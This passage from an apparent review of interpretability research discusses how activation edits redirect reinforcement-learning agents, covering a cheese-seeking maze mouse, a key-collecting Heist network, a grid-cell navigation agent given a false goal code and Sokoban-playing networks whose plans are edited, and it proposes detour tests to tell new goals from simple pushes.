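No one seems to have directly replicated the channel 55 edit in 2025 or 2026. In 2023 Turner tested the cheese subtraction on the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, which differed in the size of the corner block where cheese appeared during training. It worked on every network that ever went out of its way for cheese, though less cleanly on some, so the result was probably not a quirk of one training run. But all of these networks have the same design and learned on the same kind of loop-free maze. The subtraction also only makes the mouse ignore the cheese and does not send it to a new place.

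*How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target* is modeled on the maze study. It used a smaller network, with five convolutional layers instead of fifteen, in a game where the agent may have to collect keys in a fixed order before it can reach a gem. It calls replication in other environments and network designs the most critical future work.

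## A key-collecting network steered to a different key

The study with keys and a gem is a master's thesis that Jonathan Shock supervised at the University of Cape Town. Its author is probably Ben Sturgeon, whose profile on the funding site Manifund describes a master's degree with Shock on the inner workings of networks trained by reinforcement learning. Mini and colleagues' mouse had only one kind of object to look for, so their edit could change where it went but not which kind of object it sought. With several objects in the maze, an experimenter can test whether an edited agent seeks a particular object or only heads for the place where that object happens to be.

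### A thief that likes blue keys

In the game Heist, an agent must steal a gem from a maze. According to *EnvGen* (2024), which trained other agents on the same game, the gem sits behind three layers of coloured locks, and the agent must open the blue lock before the green one. In a full level the agent therefore collects the blue key, then the green, then the red. Some levels have fewer keys, and the simplest have none. The agent scores only for reaching the gem.

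The Cape Town researcher trained a small network on an endless supply of new levels for about 800 million steps, until it had mastered the game. The network's convolutional layers process a picture of the maze region by region, and a few further layers then select the move.

For most of the tests, the researcher built a maze with four arms and put the blue key, the green key, the red key and the gem in different arms. The maze had no locks, so the keys were useless and the agent could have gone straight to the gem. It went to the blue key first in 93% of runs. This is a habit from training, similar to the turn that Packard and McGaugh's rats kept repeating after two weeks of practice, and any edit has to overcome it.

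### One constant added to a whole layer

The first edit, an offset, adds the same number to every activation in a layer. The idea came from a simpler experiment in a T-shaped maze. The researcher recorded the network's activations along the same walk four times, with a different object at the end of the arm each time. The same channels responded to all four objects, including the green key and the gem. They rose and fell in nearly the same way, with an average correlation of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in a later one, but the overall level of activation differed between objects. If that level determines which object the network goes for, raising or lowering it should change the network's target.

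In conv4a, the later of the two layers, an offset of +4.8 made the agent take the green key first in 94% of runs, and an offset of −5.8 made it take the red key first in 52%. The earlier layers were more sensitive. In conv2a, an offset of only +0.30 sent the agent to the red key in 75% of runs. Steering the agent to the gem worked worst in the later layers, with a best result of 3% in conv4a compared with 50% in the first layer.

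The 94% is impressive, but two things weaken it as evidence of a new goal.

- The researcher tried a range of offsets and looked at where the agent went, and warns that it is hard to know in advance which value will lead to which object. So the green key was not an edited target in the sense of the full test, where the experimenter names the target first. This is easy to repair, by choosing the offset on one set of mazes and measuring it on another.
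- An offset could in principle make the agent favour one direction. The researcher randomised the objects' positions within the arms, which could mean that the keys swapped arms between runs or only that each key moved about inside its own arm. If they swapped arms at random, an agent that always walked up would find the green key there in about 25% of runs, and 94% would rule that out. If each key kept its own arm, 94% is what a simple push would produce.

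Probe results give some reason to doubt that the edit merely pushes the agent in a direction. The researcher trained probes on each layer to predict which object the agent should collect next and which way it should move. The object probes were 99.3% accurate in conv3a but only 76.8% accurate in a layer near the end of the network, while the direction probes improved slightly, from 63.6% to 67.3%. The researcher infers that the network identifies its target first and then works out how to get there. If so, an offset in the convolutional layers would change the target before the network had computed a route. However, the separation isn't very sharp, and both kinds of probe dropped to chance in the last layer, which the researcher describes as feeding the final choice of action. That layer must still contain information about direction in some form, so a low probe score does not show that the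 information is missing.

### Acting as if the blue key were gone

Adding a positive constant sends the agent to the green key because it makes conv4a's activations look as they normally would later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. The researcher found that the layer's activations are strongly negative in the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the activations around that object jump to nearly zero. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of a level to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects.

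If this is right, the offset gives the agent false information about how far the game has progressed, rather than a new preference for green keys. The agent then does what it would always do at that stage. This is close to a belief edit, although the false belief is about progress rather than location.

Removing the blue key from the four-armed maze could test this. The unedited agent should then go for the green key first. With the +4.8 offset added, the agent should still go for the green key if that key is its goal, but should go for the red key if it is acting one stage ahead. The published summary of the thesis does not report this trial.

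The explanation also doesn't account for why the −5.8 offset often sent the agent to the red key. Lowering the activations should imitate an earlier stage of the game, but there is no stage before the blue key. The researcher suggests there may be some kind of wraparound effect but is not certain.

### Zeroing parts of the maze

The second edit tested the negative markings more directly. The researcher set the activations in chosen regions to zero, roughly the value they take once an object there has gone. The maze stayed the same, and the agent could still walk anywhere.

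In the example shown, the unedited agent went to the blue key. When the researcher zeroed the left, bottom and right arms, the agent went up to the green key instead. In every test in the four-armed maze, it went to the region the researcher had not zeroed. Anyone who saw only these runs would naturally conclude that the edit had switched the agent from blue keys to green ones.

The researcher then shuffled the objects among the arms and zeroed regions again. Suppose the left, bottom and right arms are zeroed, and compare an agent that wants the green key with one that stays out of zeroed arms:

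| Where the green key is | Agent that wants the green key | Agent that stays out of zeroed arms |
|---|---|---|
| Top arm | Goes up to the green key | Goes up to the green key |
| Left arm, with the red key at the top | Goes left to the green key | Goes up to the red key |

The agent stayed out of the zeroed arms whatever they held. It had reached the green key in the earlier runs because the key was in the only other arm. When objects are placed at random, the green key is in that arm in only a quarter of layouts, so a few shuffled runs are enough to tell whether the agent is seeking the green key or avoiding the zeroed arms.

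A detour test would not have revealed this, because it leaves the green key in the top arm. If two corridors led there and the experimenter blocked one, an agent would take the other whether it wanted the green key or wanted to reach the top arm for some other reason. Shuffling the objects separated the key from its location, much as the cross-maze separated the place a rat went from the turn it made to get there.

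The researcher also looked for the smallest set of channels that would produce the effect by dropping channels from the edit one at a time as long as it kept working. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels kept the agent out of any chosen region in every run. Zeroing only 12 of those 13 could lower the success rate by up to 25%.

It is less clear that the agent was actively avoiding those regions. The thesis uses the word "repulsion", but explains that zeroing removes the signal that a region is worth visiting. An agent with no reason to enter an arm will stay out of it, just as a repelled agent will. An obstacle test could distinguish the two if the zeroed region lay on the way to something else. An experimenter could zero the activations for a stretch of the corridor that leads to the only remaining key, and leave a longer corridor open beside it. A repelled agent should take the longer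 corridor, while an agent that had merely lost interest in the zeroed stretch should walk straight through it.

If the agent does walk through, zeroing works much like Mini and colleagues' subtraction of the cheese. The edit hides some of the items left in the maze from the agent, which still collects the ones it detects.

### Numbers the network never normally produces

The researcher also tried an edit more like the one on channel 55. In a maze with one object at the end of each arm, they set a single channel to a high value at a single location. This could redirect the agent to a chosen object, and different ranges of values in the same channel worked for different objects.

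Most of the values that worked were higher than 99.9% of the network's normal activations. Training had adjusted the later layers to handle ordinary values but had not determined what they should do with extreme ones. Even when the edit reliably sends the agent to the green key, it may do so by triggering a computation that plays no part in how the agent normally chooses a key. The researcher gives the same warning about offsets, which also push the layer into states it does not reach in normal play.

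The researcher treats zeroing as the stronger evidence about how the network picks its targets, because zero is a normal value. But the combination of a zeroed region and a visible object may be unusual. In normal play a region goes to zero when its object disappears from the picture, whereas here the picture still showed an object in every zeroed arm.

In a detour test, this matters a great deal if the experimenter wants to know how the network ordinarily chooses between keys, but less if the question is what the edited agent is pursuing now. An agent that reached the green key by a series of varied and difficult detours would be pursuing that key, however strange the number that caused it to do so.

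An extreme edit may also damage the agent's competence. At the largest offsets, more runs ended without the agent collecting any object. One control is to leave only the green key in the maze, so that the agent should go to it with or without the offset, and test whether the offset makes the agent less likely to reach it.

### The green key behind the blue lock

The researcher measured what the unedited agent does in the same maze and, for the zeroing edit, also moved the objects. The study did not test plasticity. The four-armed maze has no locks, so the agent could walk directly to any object, and the researcher never closed a route after an edit.

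Heist would allow a very good test of plasticity. An experimenter could put the green key behind the blue lock, add the +4.8 offset, and see whether the agent fetches the blue key first. This would require the agent to turn away from the green key, its edited target, and collect the blue key, which the same offset makes it pass over when there are no locks. An unedited language model did something similar when it fetched a key to get through a locked door. The summary of the thesis doesn't report such a test on the edited network.

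The test has a catch, which is that the unedited agent also collects the blue key first. If the edited agent does the same, the offset may simply have stopped working. The experimenter therefore needs to compare several levels with the same offset, including one where a blue lock is present but does not stand between the agent and the green key:

| What the offset does | No locks | Green key behind the blue lock | Blue lock guards only the red key |
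|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Blue key first | Blue key first | Blue key first |
| Works only in mazes without locks | Green key first | Blue key first | Blue key first |
| Pulls the agent straight toward the green key | Green key first | Stuck at the lock | Green key first |
| Makes the agent act as if it already had the blue key | Green key first | Stuck at the lock | Green key first |
| Makes the agent pursue the green key | Green key first | Blue key, then green key | Green key first |

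The 94% result covers only the first column, where four of the five explanations predict the same behavior. Only an agent that pursues the green key should fetch the blue key when it needs to and ignore it otherwise. Getting stuck at the lock would be harder to interpret, since a simple pull and a false belief about the blue key both predict it.

The experimenter should also keep watching the agent after it picks up the blue key. The network's activations then rise on their own, and the offset still adds to them. If the offset makes the agent act one stage ahead, it may ignore the green key and head for the red one.

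## A navigating agent given a false goal location

The offsets that steered the key-collecting network pushed its activations outside their normal range. In 2018, five years before the cheese-maze study, researchers at DeepMind and University College London redirected an agent using a signal it had produced at another spot in the same room, which avoided this problem.

Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) built the agent in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* to test a theory about how mammals find their way. Grid cells are neurons near the hippocampus that each fire at many places, which form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. According to the theory, an animal finds the straight line to a remembered place by comparing its grid cells' current activity with their activity when it was last there.

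### A stored code for the goal

The agent's grid network tracks its position. It receives noisy readings of the agent's speed and rate of turning, and an occasional correction based on what the agent sees. The activations in one of its layers encode the agent's current location. During training, about a fifth of the units in that layer came to behave like grid cells without being designed to.

A second part, the policy network, chooses the moves. It receives the camera image, the code for the current location, and a goal code, which is a copy of the location code from when the agent last reached the goal. Until the agent first reaches the goal, the goal code is all zeros and the agent has to search.

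Two such codes can together give a distance, as an example in a corridor with numbered steps shows. Suppose one group of units repeats its pattern every 3 steps and another every 4. An agent at step 2 has remainders of 2 and 2, while a goal at step 7 has remainders of 1 and 3. Subtracting the agent's remainders from the goal's gives −1 and 1, which is the same as 2 and 1 on cycles of 3 and 4. Among distances of less than 6 steps in either direction, only 5 steps forward gives those remainders. The agent can work out this distance without having walked between the two places.

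The policy network had to learn how to use the two codes, because Banino and colleagues did not program this subtraction into it. They could read the distance and direction of the goal from the network's activations.

### Swapping the code

The edit took place in a square virtual room, 2.5 metres wide, with an unmarked goal. Each arrival at the goal earned the agent ten points and moved it to a random place. Banino and colleagues report an average of 289 points per 90-second episode, roughly one arrival every three seconds. Once the agent had found the goal, it typically went straight back from wherever it was placed. An agent trained without the goal code averaged 123 points.

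After the agent's sixth arrival at the goal, Banino and colleagues replaced the stored goal code with the code from a random point that the agent had visited. The agent went directly to that point and circled it, although there was no goal there. The researchers plot the agent's path, but they don't report how many false codes they tried or how often the agent reached the false location.

The edit was well designed because the false code set the target before the agent moved and was a signal the grid network could normally produce. The swap didn't change the policy network's own memory. If six visits had left any trace of the real goal's location there, the agent followed the false code anyway.

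### Circling a goal that is not there

Circling is good evidence that the edit specified a place, because the agent has to keep turning back toward the same point. An agent that had only acquired a new heading would have continued to the far wall, and one going somewhere else would have crossed the spot and left. The flies with stimulated FC2 neurons could not show this behavior, because they had only a direction to keep.

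A simple device that always turns toward a point, but moves too fast to stop on it, would also circle the point, so circling is not evidence that the agent could find another route.

Banino and colleagues compare the circling to that of rodents in the Morris water maze, where a rat learns to swim to a platform hidden under the water. On a probe trial the experimenter removes the platform, and the rat swims around the place where the platform used to be. The rat still wants to get out of the water, but its memory of the platform's location is out of date.

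If the comparison is right, the swap edited a belief. The goal code records where the agent last earned points, and replacing it gives the agent a false memory of that location without changing what it is trying to get.

The other view is also reasonable. The agent can't see the goal in this room, so once it has a goal code, going to the goal and going to the place in the code are the same thing, and nothing in training required the policy network to distinguish them. The network may have learned to move until its current code matches the stored one, in which case the stored code sets the target, much as the FC2 patch does in a fly. The circling fits both views, since the agent had never learned what to do when it reached the goal and neither got points nor was moved to a new place.

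The time the agent spends circling the false location might help show whether the edit gave it a false memory. An agent looking for something it remembers should eventually give up and search elsewhere, as it did before it first found the goal, so giving up would favour a false memory. Endless circling would be only weak evidence against one, because the agent cannot correct the false code while the experimenter keeps it in place.

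### New routes for unedited agents

Banino and colleagues tested routes separately, on agents of the same design whose goal codes they had not replaced. One test used a version of the sunburst maze, which Tolman and two colleagues introduced in 1946. Tolman's group trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then removed the path and gave them a choice of new arms leading in different directions. Edvardsen, Bicanski and Burgess (2019), in *Navigating with grid and place cells in cluttered environments*, note that 19 of the 56 rats eventually chose the arm pointing straight at the food. They also note that other researchers have challenged the method and found the result difficult to reproduce.

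In the linear version, five parallel corridors separated the start from the goal, each with a door at the end nearest the start. Only door 5 was open until the agent first reached the goal, and then all five stayed open for the rest of the episode. Each time the agent reached the goal, it returned to the same starting point, facing the same way. The researchers ran each kind of agent for 100 episodes without further training.

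The agent with the grid network mostly used the doors that offered a direct route. It scored 124.1 on average. A place-cell agent, whose position signal came from units that each respond to one place, scored 60.9, and a baseline agent with no position signal scored 59.7. If this maze also gave ten points per arrival, the first agent arrived about twelve times and the others about six times each.

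The second test used a maze shaped like two letter Es, with three corridors on each side of a central room and the goal at the bottom left or bottom right. During training, the corridor that gave the shortest route on each side was closed at both ends, so the agent could not enter it or see inside. Only one of the other two corridors on each side was open at a time. In the 100 test episodes, every corridor opened after the first arrival.

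The agent with the grid network took the corridor it had never entered, which a memorised series of turns can't explain. The place-cell agent kept to the longer route it already knew. Banino and colleagues reported a gap of 1.89 standard deviations between the agents' average scores, compared with 0.27 during training.

Both tests show equifinality, but neither is a detour test. After the agent had learned where the goal was, some doors opened but none closed. The old route therefore stayed open in both mazes, and an agent that ignored the new doors would still have arrived.

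The maze in which the sunburst agents had trained came closer to testing plasticity. It had several rooms, and its doors opened or closed at random each time the agent reached the goal, so a route that had just worked might be blocked on the next trip. The agent with the grid network averaged 284 points there, 18% less than in similar mazes without doors, while the place-cell agent's score was 65% lower. A professional game player averaged 240.5 points in the maze with doors, after far less practice than the agents.

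### Testing the false code against closed doors

Banino and colleagues tested the edited agent with no obstacles between it and its target. The agents that had to find their way through doors all had their true goal codes. These results can't be combined to predict how an edited agent would handle obstacles, because the agents had also trained in different environments. An agent trained only in an empty room might follow a false code into a wall and get stuck there.

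In a combined trial, the experimenter could put a false goal code into an agent trained with the random doors, then test it in the sunburst maze. The doors are numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and the agent starts opposite door 3, with the real goal beyond door 5 and the false target beyond door 1. The agent first reaches the real goal and visits the false target, where the experimenter records the code. The experimenter then removes the real goal, replaces the agent's goal code with the recorded one, and returns the agent to the start with only door 5 open. To reach the false target, the agent has to walk away from it, go through door 5 and double back on the far side.

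Two more trials would help to interpret the result, one with all the doors open and one with the real goal back in its place, marked by the visible object that the agent learned to seek in training:

| What the false code does | All doors open, no real goal | Only door 5 open, no real goal | Only door 5 open, real goal visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in this maze | Goes to where the real goal was | Goes to where the real goal was | Goes to the real goal |
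| Pulls the agent in a straight line | Reaches the false target | Gets stuck at the closed doors | Gets stuck at the closed doors |
| Gives a false memory of the goal's location | Reaches the false target | Uses door 5 and doubles back to the false target | Uses door 5 and goes to the real goal |
| Gives a new goal | Reaches the false target | Uses door 5 and doubles back to the false target | Uses door 5, passes the real goal and doubles back |

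The detour test is the trial with only door 5 open and no real goal. It distinguishes an agent that is pulled in a straight line toward the false location from one that is trying to reach it. Putting the real goal back then helps to distinguish a false memory of the goal's location from a new goal. Walking past the real goal would be stronger evidence of a new goal than going to it would be of a false memory, because an agent with a new goal might still take the familiar object out of habit.

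The published sunburst results do not include the unedited baseline for this trial. To get it, the experimenter would have to put the real goal beyond door 1, let the agent find it, close every door except door 5 and measure how often the agent returns. The false code should also stay fixed, since the agent normally stores a new code whenever it reaches the real goal.

Path length matters here because a crude rule can also get past walls. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) used virtual houses to test a program that heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits until it reaches the other side. It reached the goal every time, but its path efficiency was only 46%, even with advance information about which way to turn at each wall. A trained network that could sense only its own movement reached the goal in 95% of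 episodes, with a path efficiency of 63%.

### When the straight line leads into a pocket

An agent that knows only the direction of its goal can do well on all the shortcuts in these mazes. Edvardsen and colleagues simulated Tolman's original sunburst maze, and their agent usually found the right arm by combining a straight-line vector to the goal with obstacle avoidance and some random exploration. It did not need a map of how places connect. Success in the sunburst maze is therefore weak evidence that an agent can plan a route.

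Such an agent has much more trouble with a cave-shaped wall. In another simulation, Edvardsen and colleagues gave an agent a vector to its nest and a tendency to veer away from nearby walls, and it got home from all 64 starting points. When they moved the nest a short way further into a cave-shaped wall, most trials failed. The agent got stuck outside the cave, where moving along the wall in either direction took it further from the nest. Brief random exploration didn't free it, because it then headed back to the same spot.

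The edited agent might fail in a pocket in the same way even if it was pursuing the false target, so a trial there would need its own baseline from the unedited agent.

Edvardsen and colleagues solved the problem by adding a map of connected places. When their agent gets stuck, it temporarily replaces the grid code for the nest with the code for a place it has already visited, and heads there first. With this method, the agent reached the nest from every starting point. The replacement is much the same operation as Banino and colleagues' swap. So a replaced goal code can help guide an agent around walls, at least in a model whose designers wrote the rule for choosing the replacement. But the agent's final destination was always the nest, and no experimenter gave it a false one.

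### Later work

No later study appears to have given this kind of navigating agent a false goal code and then blocked its route. The closest experiments either omit one of these two steps or edit something other than the goal code.

Wijmans and colleagues tested an internal edit in an environment with walls. After one agent had crossed an unfamiliar virtual house, they copied its memory into a second agent and sent that agent between the same two points. The second agent's path efficiency was 85%, compared with 63% for the first, because it skipped the first agent's wrong turns. However, the second agent received the goal's coordinates as an ordinary input. The transplant gave it knowledge of the house, which an edit in a detour test should not supply.

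*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) describes edits to a network's internal record of which maze squares connect. Switching on one feature could make the network act as though two squares were connected. These edits changed which routes the network treated as open, but not its destination. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) used a maze with an invisible target and a shortcut that could be open or closed, much like the 2018 mazes, but its agents were unedited. Arghal and colleagues used both walls and an internal edit, but scored only the agent's next move.

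Running the combined trial would require rebuilding the agent, because Banino and colleagues could not release its code, which relied on proprietary components. The maze with random doors is publicly available.

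## A Sokoban player made to avoid its shortest route

Banino and colleagues changed where an agent was heading and left its routes open. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) instead left a Sokoban-playing network's goal unchanged and edited its plan to avoid the shortest route to that goal. No wall blocked the route, and the board the network received before every move showed it open. The edit closed a route, as a detour test does, but in the agent's plan rather than in the world. Because it left the goal alone, it wasn't retargeting, unlike the edit that moved the cartoon mouse by changing one activation.

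### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around walls on an 8×8 grid and pushes four boxes onto four marked squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Researchers use the game to study planning because one careless push can make a level impossible to finish.

The player was a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a type of network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It learns from rewards, without being given a model of what its moves will do. It has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 activations for every square of the board, and the network carries these over from one move to the next. It can therefore keep a plan, unlike the maze-solving mouse, which had no memory.

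Bush and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on these activations. For each square, one predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the other predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can also predict "never", meaning that this won't happen again in the level. The probes needed only the square's own activations, since adding those of the eight neighbouring squares hardly improved the predictions. Probes trained on the board instead of the activations did far worse, so the network had already computed much of what the probes extracted.

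When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows tended to form connected paths from boxes to marked squares. These plans often had mistakes, such as a missing arrow, but the network usually corrected them within a few moves.

The edit uses the probe's own weights. A probe scores each possible answer by multiplying the square's activations, g, by a list of weights for that answer, w, and adding up the results. To make the network represent an answer, the experimenter adds that answer's weights to the activations:

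g′ = g + w

This always raises the answer's score. For example, with only two activations, g = (1, 3) and w = (2, −1) give a score of 2 − 3 = −1. The edit changes the activations to (3, 2), which raises the score to 6 − 2 = 4.

### Closing the short route

Bush and colleagues built two types of level by hand, each with a short route and a long route to the same result. In the first type, all the boxes and marked squares are in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by either route. In the second, three boxes are already next to marked squares, and the agent can push the fourth along either route. The unedited agent takes the short route in both types.

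At every step, the edit added the weights for "never" to every square on the short route. It also added the weights for one direction to the square where the long route began, which was the first square of the long path in the walking levels and the box's starting square in the pushing levels. The experimenters stopped adding the direction weights once the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it.

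The researchers rotated and reflected 25 designs of each type into eight orientations, making 200 levels per type. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the whole level by the longer route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size to the same squares.

| Layer edited | Walking, probe's weights | Walking, random weights | Pushing, probe's weights | Pushing, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
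| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 80.6% is more informative than the 98.8% above it, which is the highest figure. In layer 3, the probe's weights worked about 3.6 times as often as random weights in the walking levels and about 20 times as often in the pushing levels.

The random weights did surprisingly well in the walking levels. Each figure for random weights is an average over five sets, and the results for walking in layer 3 had a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one set must have worked in roughly two thirds of the levels or more. Disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it, whatever the disturbance represents. The experimenters chose those squares because they knew where the short route was, so even the random edits used some of their knowledge.

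The eight orientations show that the network wasn't simply favouring one side of the board, but they don't rule out that the edit merely pushed the agent the right way at the start. The experimenters rotated the direction edit along with each level, so such a push would have worked equally well in all eight.

### What the agent had to work out

The edit specified nothing about the long route beyond its first step or push. In the examples shown, the probes decoded a plan along the long route by the fourth step. The agent seems to have shown plasticity by rebuilding the route toward a goal that the edit had not changed.

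In the walking levels, a simpler agent might have managed this too. If a path has few branches, an agent that takes the first step and avoids the "never" squares could reach the boxes just by continuing to walk. Pushing a box is harder to explain this way, because to turn a box round a corner, the agent has to leave the box's route and walk to another side of the box before pushing again.

Bush and colleagues varied the number of squares with a direction edit from zero to three, and varied the strength of the whole edit by multiplying the weights. Marking extra squares on the long route raised the success rate when the edit was weak but lowered it when the edit was strong, probably because the activations had moved too far from their normal range. So at low strengths, the agent's success in finding the detour was partly due to the direction edits. The version with no direction edit is the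 closest to an ordinary detour test, where nobody points the agent toward the open route.

Bush and colleagues also tried the opposite, keeping the directions and dropping "never". This reduced success much more in the walking levels than in the pushing levels, which require more of the agent. They suggest that the network plans its own path largely by avoiding certain squares, but relies less on this when planning a route for a box. A first push can also be hard to undo. Once the box has moved away from the short route, carrying on may be the best option left, even if the short route is still open in the agent's plan.

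### Solving levels it normally fails

In another set of 200 levels, the edit improved the agent's route. In these levels, one box is next to a marked square at the entrance to a corridor, and another box is at the far end. The unedited agent pushes the near box onto the marked square, which blocks the corridor, and it fails every level. If the experimenters make it stand still for a few steps at the start, it solves most of the levels, because the network uses the extra time to improve its plan.

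Bush and colleagues got a similar improvement without the pause. In one version, they edited only the marked square at the corridor's mouth, adding the weights for the agent stepping onto it on its way in. Although this edit gave no direction for the box, in many cases the agent moved the box out of the way, went in and solved the level. The network had apparently combined the edited step with the rest of its plan and dropped a push that conflicted with that step.

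This version worked very well in layer 2. An edit that gave only the direction for the box did no better than random weights in that layer, but it worked much better in layer 3. Both edits only helped the agent reach a goal it was already pursuing.

### Real walls in unedited runs

Bush and colleagues also tested the agent by changing the level without editing the network. In five example levels, they let the agent form a plan, then added a wall across a box's planned route after the agent's first step. In all five, the decoded plan changed to another route to a marked square. In one, the agent had planned to push a box straight down, and the new plan took the box right, down, left and then up.

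When a wall vanished and opened a shorter route, the plan switched to it in three of the five examples and kept the old route in the other two. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network treats some plans as complete and stops searching for better ones. As in Banino and colleagues' mazes, the old route stayed open, so missing the shortcut isn't evidence that the agent lacked a goal.

These ten examples show plans rather than success rates, so they don't supply an unedited baseline. An experimenter could easily get one by putting a real wall on the short route in each handmade level and recording how often the unedited agent finishes by the long route. If the wall and the "never" edit produced the same paths, the edit would probably work like a false belief that the route is blocked.

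### Harder levels and shorter-lived edits

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied another DRC and tested edits on difficult levels from a standard collection instead of handmade ones. Their edit was more precise. It raised an answer's score to a fixed value, unless the score was already higher, and set the other answers' scores to zero. They counted how often the edit changed the agent's behavior at that point as intended.

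Edits to the direction of a box worked in 49.3% of cases, and edits to the agent's own direction in only 7.1%. The second figure is far below Bush and colleagues' 98.8%, but the tests differ a good deal. Bush and colleagues used handmade levels with a second route to a solution, and they edited the whole short route. In an arbitrary position in a hard level, the agent may have no reasonable alternative.

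The box edits tended to fail when they would have caused an obvious deadlock, such as pushing a box against a wall that it would later have to leave. When the researchers tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked without a deadlock, the success rate rose to 82.5%. If the edits only steered the agent to one side, their success would not depend on whether the level could still be solved, so this is some evidence that the edited direction was competing with the agent's existing goal.

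When the researchers stopped a bad edit partway through, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. This looks like persistence, and it may explain why Bush and colleagues repeated "never" at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote in 2024 that both results may instead have come from the network malfunctioning on contradictory information. They had edited only the square where the box or agent stood, so the activations elsewhere still held the old plan.

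### How the network extends a plan and drops dead ends

A later study by some of the same researchers, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains how the network can rebuild a plan around a closed route. It found that the plan can be read without probes, because 59 of the network's 96 channels hold parts of it directly. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation at a square means the agent will push a box right from there. When the researchers stopped these 59 channels from carrying information from one move to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37.

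The network builds a route in roughly this way:

1. It puts high activations next to the boxes and next to the marked squares.
2. At each pass, its weights extend these segments by a square, forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Where two directions compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.
4. Where a segment runs into a wall, the activation turns negative. The negative value spreads back along the segment and erases it, which lets a weaker alternative grow.

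In the last step, the network drops dead ends. In one large level, a segment growing backward from a marked square went up past a junction, turned right and hit a wall. The negative values spread back to the junction, and the segment started again along the other branch, where it met the segment coming from the box.

To check this, the researchers forced the activations at the wall to be positive. The network's plan then kept the dead end and continued straight through the wall. This edit was the reverse of the one by Bush and colleagues, which had closed a route that was open in the world. When the researchers repeated it in cases from 512 levels, it stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading 85.1% of the time in channels for distant moves and 48.9% of the time in channels for the next few moves.

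The "never" edit may work by a similar mechanism. If adding the weights for "never" lowers the plan channels at a square, the network would treat that square much as it treats a wall and plan a route around it in the same way. Nobody has tested this directly, and the two groups studied separately trained networks, although Taufeeque and colleagues found the same basic mechanism in four more networks of their own.

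### Does the agent want the shortest route?

Another edit in the 2025 study shows that this network doesn't compare the lengths of routes. The researchers used a level with two routes from a box to a marked square, one 13 squares long and one 7. They set the network's starting activations to encode all but the last two squares of each route. The network completed both routes and chose the longer one. When the researchers instead left out three squares of the long route and two of the short one, it chose the short one.

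The researchers concluded that the network prefers whichever valid plan is nearest to completion. It usually takes the shortest route because short segments join up sooner. The test used a single level, and the edit supplied nearly all of the route, so it is little evidence about finding detours. But the edit was made only in the starting state, and the agent took the long route without any "never" edit to keep it off the short one. This also makes Bush and colleagues' result less surprising, because once the long route has joined up, nothing in this mechanism would make the agent abandon it for being long.

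The most reliable edits in the study are the least informative about the agent's goal. Four channels collect the agent's next move just before the network acts, and editing them changed the move in 99.7% of cases, compared with 86.3% for editing the box channels. The first edit works better because it acts after planning is over. It makes the agent take the step the experimenter chose without changing where the agent is trying to go, so a high success rate on single moves is not evidence of a new goal.

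### Editing a route and editing an end

Sokoban blurs the difference between route and goal, because the marked square a box goes to is both the end of that box's route and a means of solving the level. In the 2024 study's closest equivalent to editing this intermediate goal, researchers trained a probe to predict which marked square the agent would fill next, then edited the activations to change the probe's prediction. The agent acted on the changed prediction in only 4.6% of cases. The probe was rather inaccurate, so this doesn't show that the network has no such representation. Still, researchers have had much more success changing routes than destinations in these networks.

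Bush and colleagues' experiment closes a route and scores whether the agent still reaches its goal, but it doesn't edit the agent's target, which a full detour test also requires. The obvious place to try such an edit is the eight channels that, by Taufeeque and colleagues' labels, mainly represent where the marked squares are. An experimenter could remove one marked square from the board and edit those channels as if it were somewhere else. Once the decoded plan led a box there, the experimenter could block the planned route with a real wall.

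A real wall would be better here than a "never" edit, which relies on the experimenter's knowledge of the route. The wall should also leave a fairly easy way round. Taufeeque and colleagues note that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle's shape, sometimes changes which plan the network picks for no apparent reason. The unedited baseline would use the same wall, with a real marked square at the edited location.

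## Controllers that send a sequence model to chosen subgoals

Edits to Sokoban-playing networks changed the agent's route much more reliably than its destination. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google used edits to set the destination. They trained one matrix for each target and applied it inside a frozen network at every step. The edited network had to reach a series of targets among obstacles that changed position from trial to trial.

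### Predicting agents whose goals are hidden

A sequence model predicts the next item in a series from the earlier ones, as a language model does with words. Kobayashi and colleagues trained one on records of other agents visiting coloured squares in a set order, and it learned to predict each move from what had happened so far. The records contained no rewards and no statement of where an agent was going. The model becomes an agent itself if an experimenter carries out the moves it predicts.

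One of the two worlds was a 7×7 grid with eight coloured squares and four walls, where the model was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In the other, the model controlled the eight joints of the ant, a simulated four-legged robot, as it walked across a 4×4 floor with four colours and one wall. This model was a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of the past, whereas a transformer looks back at earlier steps directly.

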